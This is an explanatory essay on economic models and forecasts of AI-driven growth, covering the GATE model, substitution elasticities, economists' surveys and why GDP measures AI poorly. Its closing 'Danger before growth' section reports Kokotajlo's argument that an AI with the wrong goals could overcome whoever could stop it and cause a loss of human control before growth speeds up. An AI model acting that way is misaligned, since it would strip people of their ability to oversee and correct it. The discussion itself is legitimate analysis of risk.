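The default value of a, the time it takes to expand chip production without great difficulty, is two years. The exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. Expanding the stock of chips by half in one year then costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs 10 times. Doubling the stock of ordinary machines and buildings in a year would cost only 1.5 times the normal price.

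The planner uses some compute to train models and the rest to run them. The effective compute of the largest training run, C_T, determines which tasks AI can do. GATE arranges all tasks from easiest to hardest and assumes that AI can already do 10% of them. Once C_T passes a starting level C₁, the share of tasks f that AI can do follows this equation:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C_T / C₁) / log(C₂ / C₁)

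At C₂, AI can do every task. The default value of C₂ is about 10^36.5 operations, some 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation. Better software would supply part of that increase. The default is based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. With the default settings, each tenfold increase in C_T beyond C₁ lets AI do roughly another 15% of tasks.

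A model can also make up for too little training by running for longer. In GATE, this can extend its abilities as much as a training run about 300 times larger would, but the hardest tasks this makes possible take 100,000 times as much compute to run.

The number of digital workers on a task, N, depends on how much compute the planner gives it:

N = C_N / r

C_N is the compute used for that task each year, and r is the compute needed to match one human worker. For the hardest tasks, r is about 10^24 operations a year, or about 30 H100 chips per worker. This is roughly 500 times the compute per worker assumed in the earlier calculation that Plan A's 5 billion H100-equivalents could replace 80 billion office workers. At GATE's figure, those chips would replace about 150 million people at the hardest tasks, unless software became more efficient.

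Finally, people and digital workers combine with capital to produce output:

Y = A × W^(1−α) × K^α

Y is world output, W is the total amount of work done, and K is the stock of machines and buildings. A is general productivity, which GATE holds constant, and α is how strongly output depends on capital, set to 0.35 by default. Users can add a natural resource in fixed supply, such as land, but the default settings leave it out.

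### Elasticity of substitution

W is not the sum of all work, because tasks depend on one another. A hospital that gets unlimited diagnoses from AI but no more nurses can treat only a few more patients. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If automated work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, customers buy about σ% more of it per unit of human work.

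The standard production function for this situation has a constant elasticity of substitution:

W = (h × P^ρ + (1 − h) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

h is the share of tasks that only people can do, P is the amount of work done in each of those tasks, and M is the amount done in each automated task. GATE adds up every task separately, but the result is the same if all automated tasks receive equal amounts of work.

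The table shows how far total work W can rise if humans keep doing one tenth of tasks, P stays at 1, and M grows from 1. If the stock of machines and buildings grows in proportion to output, output rises by the same factor as W.

| Elasticity of substitution | M = 10 | M = 1,000 | M without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17, GATE's lowest setting | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.61, GATE's default | 6.3 | 30 | 35 |
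| 1 | 7.9 | 500 | No limit |
| 2 | 8.7 | 820 | No limit |
| Any, with no human tasks left | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

If tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, the tenth of the work that humans still do limits output to 1.6 times its original level, even if the other nine tenths become free. At GATE's default elasticity, output could still rise 35-fold. If the elasticity is 1 or more, or if AI takes over the last human tasks, human work does not limit output.

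The limits also depend on what people do after AI takes over their work. If everyone moved to the remaining tenth of tasks, P would rise from 1 to 10 and each limit in the table would be ten times higher.

Abundant AI work adds so little in the end because its price falls so far that customers spend little on it, which economists call a Baumol effect. With the default elasticity and M at 1,000, the automated nine tenths of tasks would earn only about 9% of all payments for work and the human tenth would earn the other 91%, so making the automated part even cheaper would hardly matter.

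GATE's default elasticity comes from studies that measured how easily the US economy substitutes capital for labour and found values between 0.45 and 0.87. These studies may be a poor guide to how easily one task can replace another, especially in an economy where AI does most tasks.

### Growth rates under default and cautious settings

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (June 2025), Potlogea and Ho ran the model and found that, under its default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. It passes the explosive threshold of 30% a year when AI can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks left to people to hold growth back much more, but even much lower elasticities usually did not prevent a surge in the first five years.

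A formula in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, the survey by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, helps explain this result. If digital workers are plentiful and people move to the tasks that AI can't do, total work is proportional to:

h^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With GATE's default elasticity, the exponent is about −2.54. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, h falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and total work rises by 89%. That is growth of about 14% a year if the change takes five years, but only about 3% a year if it takes 20. Partial automation can therefore cause very fast growth if it happens quickly.

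GATE also has three optional settings that make it more cautious:

- Investors count only part of the benefits of AI research, because others will share in them.
- Investors are unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- Workers can't move to a new task when AI takes over their old one.

Potlogea and Ho ran the model with all three turned on and with investors assuming a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. Growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. It became explosive only around full automation.

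In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Growth comes this early partly because the model's planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. This is worthwhile in the model because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do their work. Making investors count fewer of the benefits of research barely changed the amount invested. Adding uncertainty about automation reduced it to about 15% of world output, still far more than actual investment in AI.

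Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large. Investors may fear regulation or high taxes, doubt that robots will work, or follow what others do. They may also see something the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is also a reason to distrust GATE's dates, since the model's early surge depends on investment that did not happen.

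Several of the most uncertain settings mainly affect when explosive growth starts. These include the compute needed for full automation, the point at which automation starts to rise, and the cost of expanding chip production quickly. The elasticity of substitution and the share of tasks that humans keep doing have more effect on how much growth is possible. The gap between C₁ and C₂ affects both timing and extent, because a smaller gap means AI takes over the remaining tasks faster.

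GATE could overestimate or underestimate growth. It does not separate office work from physical work, so its digital workers need compute but no robots. It also leaves out shortages of training data and the time companies take to adopt new technology. These omissions could make its growth forecasts too high. Its forecasts could be too low because it leaves out any effect of AI on general productivity and does not allow for an intelligence explosion in software that far outpaces the economy. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

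### Research, construction and physical limits

Four years before GATE, Tom Davidson, who later criticised Plan A's growing stock of chips, asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. He pointed out that growth has sped up over the long run. The annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

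His explanation is a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. The loop broke around 1880, when people in developed countries started to have fewer children as they became richer. AI workers could restore it, because a growing economy can build more of them. Davidson concluded that the probability of explosive growth this century was more than 10%, and his own estimate was about 30%. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises a 2023 review of the arguments on both sides, puts the odds at about even.

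One possible obstacle is that ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this by how much technology improves in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* cites an estimate of about a third of a percent for the economy as a whole. At that rate, automating research but not production would speed up growth for a while but could not keep it explosive. The corresponding estimates are above 1% for AI software and about 5% for semiconductors, high enough for automated research to keep speeding up further research. However, according to the survey, even a huge number of AI researchers might run short of information that only real economic activity can provide.

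If AI automates production too, it matters much less that ideas become harder to find. Davidson finds that, under realistic assumptions, the growing number of AI workers would more than make up for it. Epoch AI also thinks it very unlikely that difficulties in research would determine whether growth becomes explosive.

The speed of construction is harder to judge. GATE models it through the rising price of chips and other capital. Epoch AI's review finds that limits on how fast the world can build up capital are not a convincing reason to rule out explosive growth. Davidson lists other delays, such as moving materials, running physical experiments, and people's need to adjust to new technology. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at under 50%, partly because companies already grow that fast, but says he spent very little time on the question. Trammell and Korinek's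 survey is mostly about the long run, when these delays matter less, so it does little to settle how fast growth could start.

Physical limits to growth appear distant. In GATE, the heat from computing becomes a serious constraint near 2 × 10^38 operations a year, more than a million times the number Plan A's 5 billion H100-equivalents could perform. Epoch AI estimates that energy use could grow 1,000-fold and that cities could cover about 100 times as much land.

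Fixed resources could slow growth long before the world used them up, but not necessarily by much. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* considers an economy in which land and other natural resources earn 5% of income and machines earn the rest. Long-run growth is then:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

If technology improves by 1% a year, an economy in which capital earns a third of income grows by 1.5% a year. With capital's share at 95%, it grows by 20% a year. Even at that share, reaching Plan A's growth rate would take technological progress of more than 4% a year.

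### Better AI and more copies

In GATE, AI adds to output in two ways. Better AI can do more kinds of tasks, while more copies of existing AI can do more of the work it can already do. Slowing AI development reduces the growth that comes from better AI, but does not necessarily reduce the growth that comes from more copies.

The formula for total work gives a rough estimate of the losses from slower progress. The table's figures come from this formula, not from a run of GATE. They assume GATE's default elasticity and plentiful digital workers, and that people move to the remaining tasks.

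| Share of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year | Growth from better AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% a year |
| 5% | 14% a year |
| 10% | 31% a year |

If AI developed at maximum speed would take over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, halving that pace would cut economic growth from 31% to 14% a year. That would still be very fast. Davidson notes that even China never sustained growth of more than 10% a year. The world would reach the same level of output, but later.

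The effect on the number of copies depends on what governments restrict. Rules that reserve compute for customers would increase the number immediately. A ban on research into efficient software would slow its growth, because GATE starts with software efficiency growing by 70% a year, while the amount of computing a dollar of new hardware buys grows by only 27.5%. Companies could still run more copies every year under such a ban, but nearly all of the increase would have to come from buying chips.

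### Capability frozen short of full automation

Davidson notes that in one of the standard models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. To see why from the production function, suppose that governments freeze AI when it can do half of all tasks, and that each of those tasks then receives as much work as each task done by people. After that, the number of digital workers doubles every year while the number of people stays the same.

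| Year | Digital workers | Output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.36 | 36% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.72 | 26% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.04 | 19% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.30 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.49 | 8% |
| 8 | 256 | 2.79 | 2% |

Growth starts at an explosive rate and falls to an ordinary one within eight years, although the number of digital workers keeps doubling. Output can't pass 2.9 times its starting level. If AI could do everything, output in the same example would double every year.

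The level at which governments freeze AI therefore matters a great deal. The next table compares the highest possible output, given unlimited digital workers and enough capital for them, with the output of an economy in which people do all the work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Default elasticity, displaced people stop working | Default elasticity, displaced people move to other tasks | Lowest elasticity, displaced people move to other tasks |
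|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 75% | 8.4 times | 34 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times | 16 times |

Epoch AI discusses a case like the third row, in which humans keep doing 25% of tasks because people can't trust AI to do them alone. It finds this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if tasks depend strongly on one another. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach its limit in about six years at the lowest elasticity, but could keep growing at that rate for 13 years at the default elasticity if people changed jobs.

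Both tables are inferences from the production function, and a real freeze would differ in several ways. Ordinary technological progress would continue, so growth would not fall to zero. The share of tasks that AI does might keep rising for a while after a freeze on training, because cheaper chips would make it affordable to run existing models for longer on harder problems. This supports Kokotajlo's view that people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do. But AI's share could also fall, because people keep inventing new kinds of work that a frozen AI might not be able to do.

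Frozen AI might also speed up research in other fields. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* calculates that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. But Epoch AI's test of AI research suggests that the models of 2026 could not fill that role without people.

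Plan S would freeze AI while people still do many tasks, so these models imply that growth would surge and then slow. Plan A would halt AI at expert level, which is closer to full automation, where running more copies of the AI can keep growth high. *GATE* notes that such models often predict that the growth rate levels off after full automation, which resembles the steady growth in the Plan A scenario.

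Even so, few tasks are left for humans in Plan A. Only 8% of Americans have paid work in the scenario, about a sixth of today's share, so few of the people AI replaces move to other jobs. If the same were true worldwide, output could rise 200-fold under GATE's default elasticity only if AI could do about 94% of all tasks, no matter how many copies of it companies ran.

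## Lower growth forecasts and what GDP leaves out

Most forecasts of growth with advanced AI are far below Plan A's 85% a year, even when the forecasters expect AI to do a large share of office work. Some forecasters assume less capable AI. Others accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that it would change the economy so much or so quickly.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, calculated how AI might affect the US economy up to 2030. They assume that AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. A rough version of their calculation multiplies four numbers:

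rise in productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks within AI's reach × share of those tasks that people do with AI × gain per task

In the extreme scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14, slightly more than the 13% in the full model. The gain per task is a logarithm, so 0.8 means that productivity more than doubles. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment in computers and other capital.

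| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that people or companies do with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
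| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The 15.4% is growth in the final year only. From the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, growth averages about 8% a year in the extreme scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 2.3% in the modest one.

Korinek and colleagues do not present the scenarios as predictions or attach probabilities to them. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out robots. It also leaves out some of the ways AI research could speed up automation, so even the extreme scenario is not an upper limit.

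They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario.

### A survey of economists

The best evidence on why forecasts differ comes from a survey that asked separately about AI's capabilities and its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

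Participants forecast the "annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product" of the US from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and again from 2045 to 2050. They gave one overall forecast and one for each of three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI was as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than that person's salary. The descriptions covered what AI could do but left out how widely people used it.

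| AI progress by the end of 2030 | What AI can do in freelance programming | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of the jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | Everything, at least as well as any person | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

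Overall, the economists forecast growth of 2.5% a year, a little above most official forecasts. In the rapid scenario, AI can also run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. Yet the economists expected this scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth.

The forecast for 2025–29 is a weak test because that period ends before the AI in the description has to exist. The forecast for 2045–49 is more informative because companies would have had about 15 years to use such AI by then. The economists' median for that period in the rapid scenario was still only 3.5% a year, and the AI experts' was 5.3%. The economists were very unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7%, but even the top of that range is far below Plan A's forecast.

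Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about how much the economy would grow with a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level was likely. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

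The 0.3% is small partly because the economists think capability has little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the difference between those probabilities changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. The same difference would change the forecast by 11 points for someone who expected such AI to bring growth of 85%. The range of probabilities therefore explains why these economists disagree with one another, but not why they disagree with Plan A.

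The rapid scenario assumes AI roughly as capable as Plan A's, yet the economists expect growth of 3.5% instead of 85%. Most of this gap must therefore come from different views about what AI would do to the economy. The comparison is imperfect, because economists may have pictured different kinds of AI from the same description. Those who departed from the description mostly assumed better software and slower progress in robotics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards them.

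The economists' estimates of the probabilities of different rates of AI progress have become outdated faster than their growth forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but AI already finds such solutions in mathematics. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's participants did, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

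People may also expect capable AI without working out how it would affect output. In this survey, the public's median forecast was growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–29. The answers that Korinek and colleagues collected imply about 3.7% a year over the same period, although they surveyed different people at a later date.

### RAND's agents and Epoch AI's robots

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated an economy like that of the US from 2025 to 2045. In one version, AI is only a tool that makes people more productive, so the number of people still limits growth. In the other, AI agents are additional workers and researchers, and their number rises with the stock of compute. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, such as how many people's production work one agent does (from 1 to 10).

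The economy with agents grew by an average of 5.8% a year and the economy with tools by 2.0%. The average difference was 3.8 percentage points and the median difference was 2.6. By 2045, the economy with agents was on average 3.6 times as large as the economy with tools, but a few simulations with runaway growth raise that average a lot. At the median growth rate of 4.6%, it would be about 1.7 times as large. Runaway growth occurred mostly in simulations where AI agents made up at least 90% of researchers.

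Sytsma assumes that developers have already made the agents safe and that the change causes no major disruption. Even so, growth is much slower than in Plan A, partly because people invest only 20% to 30% of output, far less than in the calculations that came close to annual doubling.

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, extrapolated from trends instead of building a model. They expected AI to be able to do all cognitive work by about 2035, and thought this could raise growth to about 10% a year. They estimated that Americans spend 30% of their working time on tasks that someone could do entirely remotely, and that AI could take over those tasks without robots.

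Sevilla's rule of thumb is that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds one percentage point to that year's growth. Automating 30% of tasks over a decade would then add only three points a year, and companies would have to automate that share in less than four years for growth to reach 10%. The GATE model's default settings allow faster growth. Output can rise 2.5-fold if AI does 30% of tasks and the people it replaces move to other work, which is almost 10% a year over a decade.

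Sevilla and Edelman expect growth of 30% or more once machines can do every job. That would take a huge number of robots, and they imagine factories going from the first 10,000 capable robots to 100 million in about three years. They don't trust their forecasts beyond 2040.

### Where the gap comes from

| Forecast | What AI can do | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Nearly all work, including physical work | About 85% from 2033 to 2039 |
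| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Half of all tasks, all of them cognitive | 15% in the year to January 2030 |
| Epoch AI staff | All cognitive work | About 10% by 2035 |
| Sytsma, AI agents | Work as additional employees and researchers | 5.8% on average from 2025 to 2045 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' rapid scenario | Most cognitive and physical tasks | 3.5% from 2045 to 2049 |

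Capability alone can't explain these differences, since the lowest forecast has some of the most capable AI. How quickly people use it explains much more. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect workers to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. That is eventually about twice the share of tasks in Anthropic's extreme scenario. If each use brought the same gain as in that scenario, productivity would rise by about:

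0.6 × 0.62 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

Spread over 25 years, this gain adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is now about 1%. The total of 2.2% is close to the 2.5% that the economists forecast for the late 2040s. The comparison is rough, because an hour in which someone uses AI is not the same as a task done with AI. But it suggests that a gain large enough to cause a boom within four years would be barely noticeable over 25.

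The forecasts also differ in how much AI they include. In the economists' rapid scenario, AI uses 15% of US electricity in 2050, enough to run about 50 million H100-equivalents at today's level of electricity generation and with today's chips. In Plan A, the US alone has 5 billion in 2032. The economists seem to picture AI as a technology that existing companies gradually adopt, whereas Plan A describes a workforce that builds its own factories, chips and robots. Annual doubling requires that workforce to keep multiplying, and none of the lower forecasts allows it to do so at full speed.

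### Objections to very fast growth

The economists most often cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because companies had to reorganise around them. Sevilla and Edelman reply that AI can spread much faster. People already have it on their phones, its makers can add a feature overnight, and AI can write the software that connects it to a company's other systems. Companies that use it can also undercut those that don't.

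Many companies now use AI, but so far only for a little of their work. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used it, and Korinek and colleagues assume that by mid-2026 people were using it for only about 10% of the work it could affect.

Trammell gave Epoch AI an example that helps explain why. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI had to send him an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could have written the email, but Mishkin would have had to study it before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. A forecast that counted the email as automated would have predicted a gain that didn't occur. Once AI can handle the call too, it can take over both tasks at once. Growth might therefore come later than such forecasts predict, but more suddenly.

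Regulation could slow growth as well. Sevilla and Edelman expect AI to dominate elections and mass unemployment to provoke drastic policies, much as Congress passed several trillion dollars of aid early in the Covid pandemic. One reply is that countries which held back would fall behind. In less than seven years, a country growing by 30% a year would overtake one five times its size growing by 2% a year. This argument is much weaker if the main countries agree on limits, as they do in Plan A.

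Shortages of energy, chips, land and materials are another obstacle to growth, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that investment responds much less to higher returns, GDP in their extreme scenario was 21% above its path without AI in 2030, instead of 32%. Shortages on that scale would remove a third of the gain, but doubling the economy every year would require far more new capital than that scenario does. The objection from shortages is strongest for the first few years, when the economy has to build its power supply and heavy industry, because the ultimate physical limits appear distant.

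If AI made most goods cheap, people might spend more of their income on things they want from other people, such as care or live performances. Output of these would grow slowly because the number of people hardly changes. The economists expect this kind of shift, with care and service jobs rising from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

The main reply is that capable robots could do much of this work too, so the argument holds only if customers prefer a person even when a machine does the job better. Spending could also move back towards AI if it invented something people wanted badly enough, such as the immortality pills Trammell mentions. Nobody has yet had to choose between such products and human services, so forecasters have little evidence about which people would prefer.

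Trammell also doubts that adding researchers always speeds up progress. Even a huge team of engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. Inventors also need time to profit from an invention before a better one replaces it, and AI companies already lose customers quickly when a competitor releases a better model. But he thinks growth models that ignore these limits could also underestimate growth. People lose a lot of time explaining their work to one another, while AI could combine the work of many researchers in one larger mind.

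### Why GDP is a poor measure of AI

Trammell argues that real GDP, which is output adjusted for inflation, isn't a quantity in the way that tonnes of steel are. He imagines an economy like that of the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, in which people consume only horses. If the number of horses doubles, real GDP doubles, so with enough horses it would exceed any figure statisticians chose for the modern economy. Yet many people today would not exchange what a middle-class American has for any number of horses.

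Statisticians avoid the problem by comparing years that are close together, when most goods are the same. They weight the growth of each good by its share of spending:

growth of real GDP ≈ the sum, over all goods, of share of spending × growth in quantity

A large change in what AI does for people can have a small effect on GDP. Suppose AI services account for 1% of spending, and in one year people use ten times as much of them while the price falls by 90%. Spending on AI stays the same, and the tenfold increase in use adds only about 2.3% to GDP (10^0.01 ≈ 1.023). GDP also leaves out much of the help that AI gives people at home.

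GDP can also rise before anyone benefits from AI, because building data centres counts towards GDP. Sevilla and Edelman think that by 2030 this investment may contribute more to GDP than the use of AI.

These problems make Plan A's 200-fold rise in GDP hard to interpret. It does not mean that people would have 200 times as much of everything they buy now, and the size of the rise would depend on how statisticians valued products that don't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some participants with high growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure. They wondered whether production in space would count, or whether the US would still exist.

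### Danger before growth

Kokotajlo argued years before Plan A that people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. More capable AI could cause both the loss of control and faster growth, but the growth could take longer. To raise world output noticeably, companies have to turn AI into products, sell them and change how people work all over the world, while an AI with the wrong goals would only have to overcome whoever could stop it.

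Kokotajlo compares this with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He accepts that the analogy is far from perfect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects growth to speed up first, because companies could turn new AI into products within months. Kokotajlo thinks either could happen first, so he argues only that growth is an unreliable warning.

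Official statistics would add to the delay. The US government publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends. In AI 2040's default forecast, AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in only two months, which could pass before the figures showed anything unusual.

A government that judged a slowdown by GDP could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If it made AI companies use most of their compute to serve customers, the economy might grow faster while research into more capable AI slowed. If a company kept a much better model for its own research, AI could advance rapidly with little effect on GDP. To know whether a slowdown was working, the government would have to measure capabilities and AI's role in research directly.

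GDP is not a good measure of the cost of slowing down. Sytsma calculates that forgoing AI agents until 2045 would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. But this calculation assumes that the agents are already safe, and the main purpose of a slowdown is to give developers time to make them safe.

GDP also does not show how much growth people would give up to be safer. Economists often assume that people will sacrifice more consumption for safety as they become richer, because each extra purchase matters less and they have more to lose. Trammell points out that new goods could reverse this. People with plenty of ordinary goods might welcome a slowdown, but people who expected AI to produce an anti-ageing pill might accept a much greater risk to get it sooner.
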